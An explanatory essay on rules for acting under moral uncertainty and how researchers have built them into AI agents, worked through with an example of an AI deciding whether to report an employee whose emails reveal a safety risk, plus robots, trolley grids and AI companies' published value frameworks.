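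The rules so far can give three different answers. In an example from Newberry and Ord, Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, in which case she should have the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30 per cent credence that the welfare of pigs matters but that of clams is negligible, which favours the linguine, and 10 per cent that all animals' welfare matters, which favours the curry. The remaining 20 per cent is in a view that forbids pork and permits the other two dishes. If Kira follows her favourite theory, she chooses the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she chooses the linguine, at 50 per cent. If she minimises expected cost, she probably chooses the curry, because it gives up a little pleasure on one view and avoids a serious wrong on others.

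### Comparing stakes between theories

Kira's expected costs are hard to work out because someone has to say how bad it is to break an absolute rule against pork compared with eating a slightly less enjoyable dinner. Newberry and Ord report that there is no widely accepted way to make such comparisons, and that philosophers dispute whether they are possible even in principle. The same problem can arise in the email case, even though the three groups used the same scale. If Group C's scoring comes from a theory on which dishonesty is the worst thing there is, its 100 may not mean the same as a 100 from Group A.

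One response is to rescale the scorings to have the same variance. The developer subtracts each scoring's mean from its costs and divides by its standard deviation, which is about 14.3 for Group A, 13.1 for Group B and 38.9 for Group C.

| Scoring | Credence | Report | Confront | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.12 | 1.16 | −1.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.51 | −1.40 |
| C | 0.25 | −1.16 | −0.13 | 1.28 |
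| Expected cost | | 0.03 | 0.64 | −0.67 |

For example, the rescaled cost of silence is 0.45 × (−1.28) + 0.30 × (−1.40) + 0.25 × 1.28, or about −0.67. That is the lowest of the three, so the AI stays silent. It would now report someone only if its credence in group C's scoring were at least about 42 per cent, with its credences in A and B still in the ratio 3 to 2.

Equal variance is attractive because it gives every theory equal influence, apart from differences in credence. But like normalising raters' answers, described earlier, it can erase real differences in stakes. Here it makes Group B's gap between reporting and silence nearly as large as Group C's.

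As with normalised ratings, the result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a philanthropist who is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter or only humans. He can fund cash transfers to poor communities (worth 10 on both views), leaflets promoting veganism (worth 20 if all sentient creatures matter and 0 if only humans do), or an attempt to eradicate a disease (worth 15 and 9). If he gives the two views equal credence and rescales their values to equal variance, he should fund the disease eradication. Now suppose he could also fund injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals (worth −50 and 0). This option increases the variance of the first view's values so much that rescaling shrinks its differences between the other three options, and he should fund the cash transfers instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the variance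 only among options that no other option beats, which would exclude the rat injections.

Some theories provide nothing to rescale because they only rank acts, with no fact about how much worse one is than another, or only sort them into permissible and impermissible. MacAskill and colleagues handle both kinds with the Borda count, treating each theory as a voter and the credence in it as its number of votes. In the email case, this again leads to silence. In general, they match the method to what each theory provides and take expected values only where they make sense.

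An absolute prohibition is harder to fit in. Suppose the developer has some credence in a theory that forbids an AI ever to disclose private messages. If she represents this as an infinite cost, the prohibition decides the case however small her credence. The exception is when another theory forbids concealing a danger, which brings back the deadlock between infinite costs described earlier. She could use a large finite cost instead, but she would have to choose the number herself because the theory doesn't provide one. A theory on which many acts are incomparable causes similar trouble. On one interpretation of the expected cost rule, any credence in such a theory makes all the options incomparable, which philosophers call infectious incomparability.

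### Fanaticism

A large finite number is enough to cause trouble. Suppose the developer adds a fourth scoring with a credence of 0.01. It gives reporting a cost of 10,000 and the other two acts a cost of 0, and the original credences shrink by 1 per cent to make room. The expected cost of reporting becomes

0.99 × 29.75 + 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ 129,

while silence falls slightly to about 35. The AI now stays silent because of a view that the developer is 99 per cent sure is wrong. Even a credence of about 1 in 1,700 would have been enough. This is fanaticism, the domination of a decision by a view held with tiny credence because it assigns enormous stakes.

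Szabo and colleagues illustrate it with a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. It can see one collapsed person in the room on the right. There is a 50 per cent chance that four people are in the room on the left. The robot has 99 per cent credence in saving as many people as it can expect to, which gives a cost of 1 for going left and 2 for going right. It has 1 per cent credence in an absolute duty to rescue a person in plain sight, with costs of 10,000 and 1,000. The expected costs are

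left: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.99

right: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.98,

so the robot goes right.

They also give what they say is the first formal definition of the problem. A rule is fanatical at a level k, between 0 and 0.5, if someone can add new theories, with a total credence of at most k, that dictate the final ranking of the acts even though the original theories would have produced a different one. This must be possible for every set of acts and every starting set of theories. Otherwise, a rule could count as fanatical merely because a view with little credence can break a tie between two others, which is harmless and happens only in special cases.

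Szabo and colleagues then prove how four rules behave.

| Rule | Credence at which added views can dominate |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | Any, however small |
| Lowest worst-case cost | Any, however small |
| Trimmed mean, ignoring up to k at each end | Anything above k |
| Median, weighted by credence | None below one half |

The trimmed mean drops a scoring's cost for an act if the cost is extreme and the credence behind it is small enough, then averages the remaining costs. With k at 10 per cent, the fourth scoring drops out of the email case. The costs return to 29.75 for reporting and 35.5 for silence, so the AI reports the employee. With k at 25 per cent, Group C's scores for both acts drop out too. The costs become 38 for reporting and 14 for silence, so the AI stays silent. A developer who uses the trimmed mean therefore has to decide for herself how little credence a view must have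 to be ignored, which is another moral choice.

The median's immunity has a more serious drawback. If one theory has more than half the credence, the median ignores all the others, even if the act counts as a massacre under them. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the best rule to be a compromise that trims moderately.

How bad fanaticism is depends on what the weights mean. If 1 per cent is a share of the public, letting that 1 per cent decide gives one person in a hundred power over the rest, which is how Szabo and colleagues see it. If it is a credence, it is less clear that fanaticism is bad, because people take precautions against unlikely disasters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that someone almost certain that only consequences matter might still reasonably refuse to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, in case killing is as wrong as other theories imply. They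 are more doubtful about a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because about 10^19 are alive at any time.

Bounding the scale offers cruder protection against fanaticism. If no act can cost more than 100, a scoring with 1 per cent credence can add at most one point to an expected cost, and the expected cost of reporting would rise only to about 30.5. Fanaticism became a problem in the email case only when the developer allowed a cost of 10,000. But the limit would also keep a real catastrophe from scoring above 100. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead, on uncertainty about facts, which suggests that every approach is reckless about tiny chances of enormous stakes, too timid about them, or inconsistent in its rankings from one choice to the next.

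### A parliament of moral theories

Some philosophers have tried to avoid both fanaticism and comparisons between theories by imagining a parliament in which moral theories have delegates. Bostrom (2009) proposed this in *Moral uncertainty*, though he called the idea a metaphor and "a bit under-determined". In Newberry and Ord's more definite version, each theory has delegates in proportion to the credence in it, so in the email case Group A's scoring has 45 delegates, Group B's has 30 and Group C's has 25. The delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises before they vote.

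Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should negotiate as if the vote were a lottery, in which an option with 25 per cent of the votes has a 25 per cent chance of winning. This gives a majority a reason to bargain with minorities. But the option with the most votes always wins, so the AI never acts on an option that almost every delegate opposed. Because the delegates are imaginary, they can be assumed to keep believing in the lottery, though real politicians would soon notice the deception.

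If the delegates in the email case made no deal, silence would get 75 votes and reporting 25, and a lottery with those odds would decide between them. By their own scoring, Group A's delegates would expect a cost of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15, Group B's 27.5 and Group C's 76.25. Confronting the employee costs 45 on every scoring, so A and B would refuse it as a compromise. But suppose someone proposes that the AI ask for a new inspection of the equipment without naming the employee, and that the three scorings give this a cost of 12, 22 and 15. All the delegates would prefer it to the lottery and would vote for it. The expected cost rule would also select this option, at 15.75, but it gives nobody a reason to look for it.

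The number of delegates depends only on credence, so nobody has to compare stakes between theories, and a theory can't gain delegates by assigning very high stakes to everything. The scoring that gave reporting a cost of 10,000 would have one delegate in a hundred. Strong feelings still have some influence, because delegates can trade votes on matters they consider minor for votes on matters they consider serious.

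Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose one act has a cost of 0 on the first of two theories and 100 on the second, another has the reverse, and a compromise has a cost of 55 on both. The expected cost rule never selects the compromise, because whatever the credences, one of the extremes has an expected cost of 50 or less. It is doubtful whether their preferred parliament would do better. With equal credences, a delegate who expects a lottery between the extremes faces an average cost of 50, so she would also reject the compromise unless she dislikes risk.

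The main objection to the parliament is that its choices can be inconsistent. Like pairwise majority voting, it can rank three acts in a cycle. Taking decisions one at a time can also produce a series of choices that every theory considers worse than some other series. A single session covering a lifetime of decisions would avoid this, but nobody could work out its result. Political theorists also disagree about how a parliament ought to work, so the metaphor doesn't come with agreed rules.

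### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the debate and the vote with a formula from bargaining theory. For each theory i, let d_i be the cost if the theories fail to agree, C_i(a) the cost of act a, and p_i the credence. The solution is the act, or lottery over acts, with the highest value of

(d_1 − C_1(a))^p_1 × (d_2 − C_2(a))^p_2 × … × (d_n − C_n(a))^p_n.

This method multiplies the theories' gains from agreement, as Levine and colleagues' proposal does with people's gains, but first raises each gain to the power of the credence in that theory. Doubling all of Group C's scores would double its gain from every act and leave the chosen act unchanged, so the theories don't need a common scale. Splitting a theory into identical copies that share its credence also leaves the choice unchanged.

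The formula needs a disagreement point, the costs d_i that result if the moral theories fail to agree, but moral theories don't actually negotiate and no fact settles what those costs would be. If the disagreement point is each scoring's own worst option, which costs 45 for Group A, 50 for Group B and 100 for Group C, the solution is a lottery in which the AI reports the employee with a probability of about one third and otherwise stays silent. If failing to agree means doing nothing, the solution is silence, because any move away from silence makes things worse for Groups A and B.

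Lotteries are an awkward way to handle moral uncertainty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor who can't decide between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. Many people in his position would like to divide the money. The bargaining approach can support dividing it even when the expected cost rule would give everything to one cause, but under that approach he could equally well toss a weighted coin and give the whole sum to the winning cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide the money would accept the coin toss.

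The bargaining solution also depends on how many decisions the agent considers together. Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and can spend $1 million on homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. She has 50 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the money matters far more than the killing, and 50 per cent in a common-sense theory with the opposite priorities. If she bargains over each question separately, she should toss a coin for each. She then has a one in four chance of killing someone and also giving the money to the homeless, which scores −9 under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If she bargains over both questions together, she follows each theory on the question that matters more under it. She lets the two die and spends the money on extinction risk, which scores 9 under both. The expected cost rule doesn't depend on how she divides up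 her decisions, as long as the moral issues are separable.

Bargaining resists fanaticism better than the expected cost rule does, but not completely, because an unfavourable disagreement point can leave a theory with high credence in a weak bargaining position. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to a version of the expected cost rule with rescaled theories. In the 2024 journal version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they called the comparison an open question.

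### The case against hedging

All these rules assume that someone unsure which moral view is right should take into account how likely she thinks each view is. The philosophers Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman deny this. They accept that doubt about facts may affect what a person ought to do, but think moral doubt does not. On their view, if reporting the employee is right, the AI should report him, whatever its developer believes about the three scorings.

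Weatherson's best-known objection is that hedging shows the wrong kind of concern. A good person helps someone because that person is in pain, or keeps a promise because she made it. Someone who multiplies their credence that an act is wrong by how wrong it would be seems to care about avoiding wrongdoing as such, which Weatherson calls a moral fetish.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that a person can care both about whether her acts are right and about the people they affect. They think someone who cared only about acting rightly would be lacking something, but so would someone who learned that an act was wrong and felt no pull to change her mind. They add that Weatherson accepts some hedging, since he allows that a person may avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. If so, a developer can hedge between the employee's privacy and his colleagues' safety without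 thinking about wrongness in the abstract.

Harman's argument is about blame. Suppose a manager is certain that cleaners' lives don't matter, and leaves a dangerous machine running where only cleaners work. If people ought to follow their moral credences, he seems to have done what he ought, which makes it hard to blame him. Harman thinks he is to blame, because a false moral view doesn't excuse him the way a false belief about the machine would. One reply is that the rule should use the credences a person ought to have on the evidence, and no evidence supports the manager's certainty. MacAskill and colleagues leave open which credences the rule should use, but they also distinguish between judging whether a person's choices fit her moral beliefs and judging whether those beliefs are true. The manager's choice fits his moral beliefs even though they are false, just as someone deceived by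 a demon can reason well and still be wrong about everything.

The positive case for hedging rests on examples like Susan's and on simpler ones. In one of these, Jane would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value but isn't sure. The risotto is as good as the foie gras if animal welfare has no moral value and better if it has some, so choosing the foie gras would risk doing wrong without any benefit. This seems hard to deny, but it supports only the principle that one shouldn't take a moral risk when there is nothing to gain, which doesn't favour the expected cost rule over its rivals.

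Suppose Susan could also pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has spent years thinking about the value of chimpanzees' welfare. Paying seems wise. But the best course is to keep the $5 and give the drug to the woman if only humans matter, or to the chimpanzee if chimpanzees matter equally. If Susan were told only to do what is in fact right, she could never have a reason to buy the letter. Likewise, that instruction could never give a developer who doubts her first round of ratings a reason to pay for another.

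Weatherson and Harman could reply that advice can be useful without being what morality requires. But a developer who accepts their view still has to give the AI some instruction, and she can't program "do whatever is right".

### Doubt about the rule itself

Someone who is unsure which scoring is right may also be unsure which rule to use. Suppose the developer has 60 per cent credence in the expected cost rule, which selects reporting, and 40 per cent in the equal-variance rule, which selects silence. To hedge between them, she needs a third rule, which she may also doubt. Weatherson uses this regress to object to the whole project.

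MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can be uncertain at any given level without being uncertain at every level at once. Nobody has infinitely many doubts, and most people struggle to say what doubt at the fourth level would mean. They sketch a procedure in which a person moves up one level at a time until she reaches a rule she has no doubt about, then follows it. They admit that the procedure never lets her act on a rule she doubts even slightly. They also note that anyone who believes in rational choice faces the same regress, because people can doubt theories of rationality too.

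The reply shows that the regress can end, but it doesn't show that the rule at the end is correct. A developer will have to stop at some rule that she can't fully justify. She can sometimes make the choice of rule matter less by looking for a better act. If the AI can ask for a new inspection without naming the employee, at costs of 12, 22 and 15, the expected cost rule and the equal-variance rule both select that request. The favourite-theory rule still selects silence, but by only two points.

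## Building the rule into an AI agent

Philosophers usually test rules for moral uncertainty on a single choice from a short list. An AI agent makes many small choices in a row, and each one changes what it can do next. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapted the rules to such agents and trained some simple ones by trial and error.

### Agents that vote

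In Ecoffet and Lehman's agent, each moral theory has a credence and its own reward function. They suspected that nobody could put theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology on a common scale, so they built two voting methods to make a theory's influence depend on its credence rather than the size of its rewards.

In Nash voting, a separate sub-agent represents each theory and starts every episode with the same budget of votes. At each step it can spend votes for or against any action. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and carries out the action with the highest total. The sub-agents train against one another, ideally until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where none could do better by changing only its own votes.

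Variance voting leaves no room for tactics. The program calculates what each action is worth on each theory and rescales the results, much as the equal-variance rule does. In a situation s, the agent picks the action a with the highest total, over all theories i, of

p_i · (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i.

Here p_i is the credence in theory i, Q_i(s, a) is the expected value, under that theory, of taking action a in situation s and of everything that follows from it, and μ_i(s) is the average of Q_i over the available actions. The standard deviation σ_i comes from the variance averaged over all the situations the agent meets, not just the current one.

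Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on versions of the trolley problem set on small grids. In the simplest, the agent can divert a trolley from a group of people towards one bystander. Harm to anyone counts under the utilitarian theory, while only harm the agent causes by acting counts under the deontological theory. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because both sub-agents used their whole voting budgets on the single decision. When the budget had to cover two trolleys in a row, the sub-agents saved some votes if little was at stake in the first.

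Variance voting responded to the number of people even with a single trolley, and the averaging helps explain why. Suppose half the trolleys are heading for 2 people and half for 10, and the agent has equal credence in both theories. If the agent diverts the trolley, the utilitarian theory counts 1 or 9 fewer people hurt, and the deontological theory counts 1 more. If the program rescaled each case by itself, these gaps would always become equal and opposite, and every case would be a tie. Averaging the variances over both cases instead gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 for the utilitarian theory and 0.5 for the deontological one. With 2 people on the track, the rescaled gaps are 0.3 for diverting and 2 against, so the agent does nothing. With 10 people, they are 2.8 for and 2 against, so it diverts the trolley.

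This matters for the email case, where the developer rescaled the three groups' scores using only that case. If Group C's scores normally vary little, averaging over many cases would give its 95-point gap between silence and reporting much more influence.

In another grid, the agent could compromise by diverting the trolley towards two people, which had a cost of 2 on the utilitarian theory and 1 on the deontological one. Pushing a large man onto the track had costs of 1 and 4, and doing nothing had no deontological cost but hurt the whole group. Variance voting chose the compromise when the two credences were close. Nash voting almost never did, because the sub-agent with slightly more credence could impose its preferred option. The exception was when the sub-agents had trained without knowing which theory they were up against, and Nash voting then occasionally found the compromise.

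Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action with a cost of 300 under the utilitarian theory and 10 under the deontological one. It was never the best option under either theory, but it increased the utilitarian variance so much that the agent often stopped diverting the trolley. If the costs are rescaled using only the case with 10 people on the track, adding the action raises the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from 50 to about 77 per cent. The philanthropist's option of injecting rats caused the same problem. Nash voting passed this test, but its training often failed to stabilise.

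The agents were tested in tiny grids with invented values, so these experiments show how the voting methods behave but not whether they would work in a home or an office. Ecoffet and Lehman showed that a developer can train an agent under many different credences and then change the credences later without retraining it, which could be useful in practice.

### Moral scores from a language model

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote each theory's values by hand, which is impossible for an agent that meets unfamiliar situations. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained separate language models for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, then combined their outputs using a version of the expected cost rule with equal credences. The training data represented the theories poorly. For utilitarianism, crowdworkers had judged the wellbeing of the person in a sentence,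 not of everyone affected. Takeshita and colleagues reported that the combined judgments were at least as appropriate as those of existing systems, but their comparison with Delphi used only 40 items and three philosophy PhD students.

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) first trained an agent on its task alone. They then prompted GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, to judge the agent's possible actions from five moral viewpoints: consequentialism, deontology, virtue, care and social justice. They combined the judgments into a reward and trained the agent further, penalising it for straying too far from what it had already learned.

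In one of two simulated worlds, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk. It should soothe five crying babies by passing through their squares and avoid waking six sleeping ones. The agent did this well, though a handwritten reward worked better. GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it would be wrong, then recommended going right anyway, even when going up was just as quick.

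In the other world, a car on a five-lane road can rescue trapped grandmothers but risks hitting other cars. The agent rescued more grandmothers than one trained on simulated human feedback, though it crashed more often than an agent trained only to drive. A handwritten reward of 400 points per rescue produced still more rescues but far more collisions. When GPT-4o-mini judged actions from the consequentialist viewpoint alone, the car mostly stayed in its lane and rescued fewer people.

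The "human" feedback came from a program that followed fixed ethical rules. Dubey and colleagues left it to later studies to test whether people agree with the agents' choices, and they recommend the method only for routine, low-stakes tasks.

Their way of combining the viewpoints also raises a moral problem, because it gives less weight to a source that conflicts with the others. The method comes from research on sensors. If four thermometers read 20 degrees and a fifth reads 90, the fifth is probably broken. But if silence in the email case is acceptable under four moral viewpoints and wrong under a fifth, the fifth may be the only one that gives enough weight to the colleagues' safety.

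### Planning when both facts and morals are uncertain

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, which limits how much an agent can spend on acting ethically, also deals with uncertainty about outcomes. In its test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla has some. In the simple version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away, and without insulin he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour. If he waits, his chance of surviving is 0.4² = 16 per cent, so the expected number of deaths is 0.84. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 per cent chance that both die, so the expected number of deaths is 0.5.

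The planner evaluates each plan in hindsight for every way it could end. An ending counts against a plan if, on one of the moral theories, another plan could have ended better and was foreseeably the better choice. For example, if only deaths matter, Hal's death after waiting counts against waiting, but Carla's death after the theft doesn't count against stealing, because stealing was foreseeably the better choice. The planner adds up the probabilities of the endings that count against each plan, counting an ending more than once if there are several objections to it, and picks the plan with the lowest total.

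A longer version had 286 combinations of situation and time. When Hal's and Carla's wellbeing ranked equally, the planner chose to steal, with a total of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked ban on theft raised the total to 0.237 without changing the choice. When the ban allowed theft with compensation, the total was 0.147 and Hal left Carla the larger of two possible sums. But when Carla's wellbeing ranked strictly first, Hal had to wait, because any risk to her outweighed any benefit to him.

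The planner ranks theories without using credences, so a developer can't specify that one theory is only slightly more plausible than another. The amount of computation can also grow exponentially with the number of possible histories, and the paper recommends the method only for small problems.

### The hospital robot

A theory may be plausible in general but hard to apply in a particular situation. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) proposes adjusting an agent's credences to account for this difficulty. Its example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that dozens of patients may need if the blockade continues, and the right contains an unconscious patient.

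The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological rule to rescue people in immediate danger. Its small computer can't predict the blockade reliably, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the robot's credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when it evaluates the left room. Rescaled to add up to 1, the credences for that room are about 0.13 and 0.87. The credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4, because the robot can easily predict what will happen to the patient.

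An agent should trust rules less in situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park makes little sense when an ambulance needs to get in.

This adjustment can violate weak Pareto, the principle that if every theory ranks one act above another, the agent should too. Szabo and Modgil show this with two theories that both favour the left room: act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which follows moral rules where they apply and calculates consequences where they don't. The robot's calculations are now unreliable for both rooms, but two-level utilitarianism has a simple rule in favour of saving the patient on the right, so that theory keeps its full credence for the right room.

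| Theory | Credence for left room | Value of left room | Credence for right room | Value of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected value | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although going left is better by one point under both theories. If it had used the original credences for both rooms, the room on the right would have scored only 1.2 and the robot would have gone left.

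Szabo and Modgil think this result may be acceptable because it resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Women once had a lower overall admission rate than men at the University of California, Berkeley, mainly because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. In most of the largest departments, women had the higher rate.

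The comparison doesn't justify the robot's choice, because that choice depends on where two-level utilitarianism happens to put its zero. If we subtract 3 from both of that theory's values, the left room is worth 1 and the right room 0. The theory's value for the left room is still one point higher, but the expected values are now 1 and 0, so the robot goes left. It would be better to treat doubt about the blockade as doubt about facts. The robot could lower its estimate of how many people the insulin will save and keep the same credences for every act. Then, whenever all the theories ranked one act above another, the expected cost rule would too.

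The paper contains proofs and invented numbers, and nobody has tested the robot, even in a simulation.

### Setting the penalty or the limit

Even an agent with a settled way of combining scores needs to weigh ethical cost against its task. Suppose that in the email case silence has a task value of 60 for the company, confronting the employee 50 and reporting him 40. With the mean costs from the three groups, a penalty gives

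stay silent: 60 − 35.5λ

confront: 50 − 45λ

report: 40 − 29.75λ.

The AI never chooses to confront him, because confronting has a lower value and a higher cost than silence. Silence has a task value 20 points higher than reporting, but reporting has a cost 5.75 points lower, so the AI switches to reporting when λ passes 20 / 5.75, or about 3.5.

The λ at which the AI switches depends heavily on the developer's credences. Suppose she treats the groups' scores as rival scorings. If she raises her credence in Group C's scores from 0.25 to 0.30 and keeps her credences in the other two in the ratio 3 to 2, the AI switches at a λ of about 1.7. If she instead lowers her credence in Group C's scores to 0.22, it switches at about 9.2.

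With a limit of 30, only reporting is permissible, so the AI reports the employee. With a limit of 40, silence is also permissible, and the AI chooses it because it has the higher task value. The limit of 30 is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If Group A had given reporting a 31 instead of a 30, the mean cost of reporting would be 30.2 and the AI would have no permissible option.

A developer can set a limit on average cost and have a program find the matching λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does this for language models, using a small set of prompts. The search is simple because raising λ never raises the average cost. At the solution, λ is a "shadow price", the reward the system gives up per unit of cost avoided when the developer lowers the limit slightly.

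But a limit on the average allows the AI to treat identical cases differently. If the company's AI faced the email case many times with an average limit of 32, it could get the most task value by reporting about 61 per cent of the employees and staying silent about the rest. An employee who was reported could reasonably ask why others in the same situation were not.

Both λ and d are moral choices that nobody asked the raters to make. The developer could ask them how much task value the company should give up to avoid 5.75 points of wrongness, but she would first have to explain what losing 20 points of task value means in practice, such as a lost contract or a week's delay.

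### The price of caution

An agent that is unsure what to do can act cautiously, but each way of doing so has a drawback. One way is to judge each act pessimistically, by its highest scores. If the AI averages only the highest quarter of the ratings for each act, the cost is 100 for silence, 50 for reporting and 45 for confronting, so it confronts the employee. This avoids the act that one group considers terrible, but the mean cost of confronting him is about 15 points higher than that of reporting him. If the AI averages the highest half instead, the costs are 60, 42 and 45, and it reports him. The developer therefore has to choose how pessimistic the AI should be, which is another moral decision.

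Preferring reversible acts keeps options open. The AI can stay silent today and report the employee tomorrow, but it can't take back a report. While it waits, though, his colleagues are working beside the uninspected equipment. If the equipment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone each day, waiting 30 days carries about a 3 per cent risk of an injury, which may be permanent. Hal's choice to wait is also reversible, since he can still go to Carla's house an hour later, but there is a 60 per cent chance that he will be dead by then.

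Asking a person can be very valuable if that person knows more than the AI. Suppose someone could tell it for certain which of the three scorings is right. It would then stay silent if the answer was A or B and report the employee if it was C, for an expected cost of

0.45 × 10 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.25 × 5 = 11.75.

That is 18 points less than the 29.75 for reporting him without asking. Nobody has such perfect knowledge, so a real adviser would be worth less. Asking also takes time, and a person who gets a hundred questions a day may start approving everything. In the email case, asking a manager what to do about the employee's messages amounts to reporting him, so the AI would need someone independent to ask, or a way to describe the problem without identifying him.

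In the email case, declining to act amounts to staying silent, which Group C gives an ethical cost of 100. A developer can easily hide this by adding a "decline" option with a task value of 0 and an ethical cost of 0. That option would beat silence once λ passed about 1.7 and would beat reporting at every higher value, so the AI would never report anyone, however heavily the developer penalised ethical costs. To avoid this, raters need to score what happens when the AI does nothing, including the harm to people it could have helped.

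### What AI companies tell their models

Anthropic relies mainly on its models' judgment in contested cases. Its constitution for Claude says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". The blog post *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’* reports that the constitution also encourages Claude to divide its confidence among ethical positions instead of adopting one fixed framework. This is close to the advice of philosophers who favour hedging, but Claude must still work out how to turn that divided confidence into a choice.

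According to Fortune (2026), the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version includes hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, and no task value is high enough to justify an exception to them.

In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic concedes that its framework is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". The article notes that many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony ahead of individual autonomy, and predicts that this will create demand for models with other values. OpenAI has dealt with some disagreements by amending its Model Spec after a public consultation.

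Leaving hard cases to a model's judgment lets it consider details that a formula leaves out. But the employee in the email case couldn't tell in advance how much weight an AI would give his privacy. If λ and the ethical costs were published, he could work out that weight and object before the AI read his messages.
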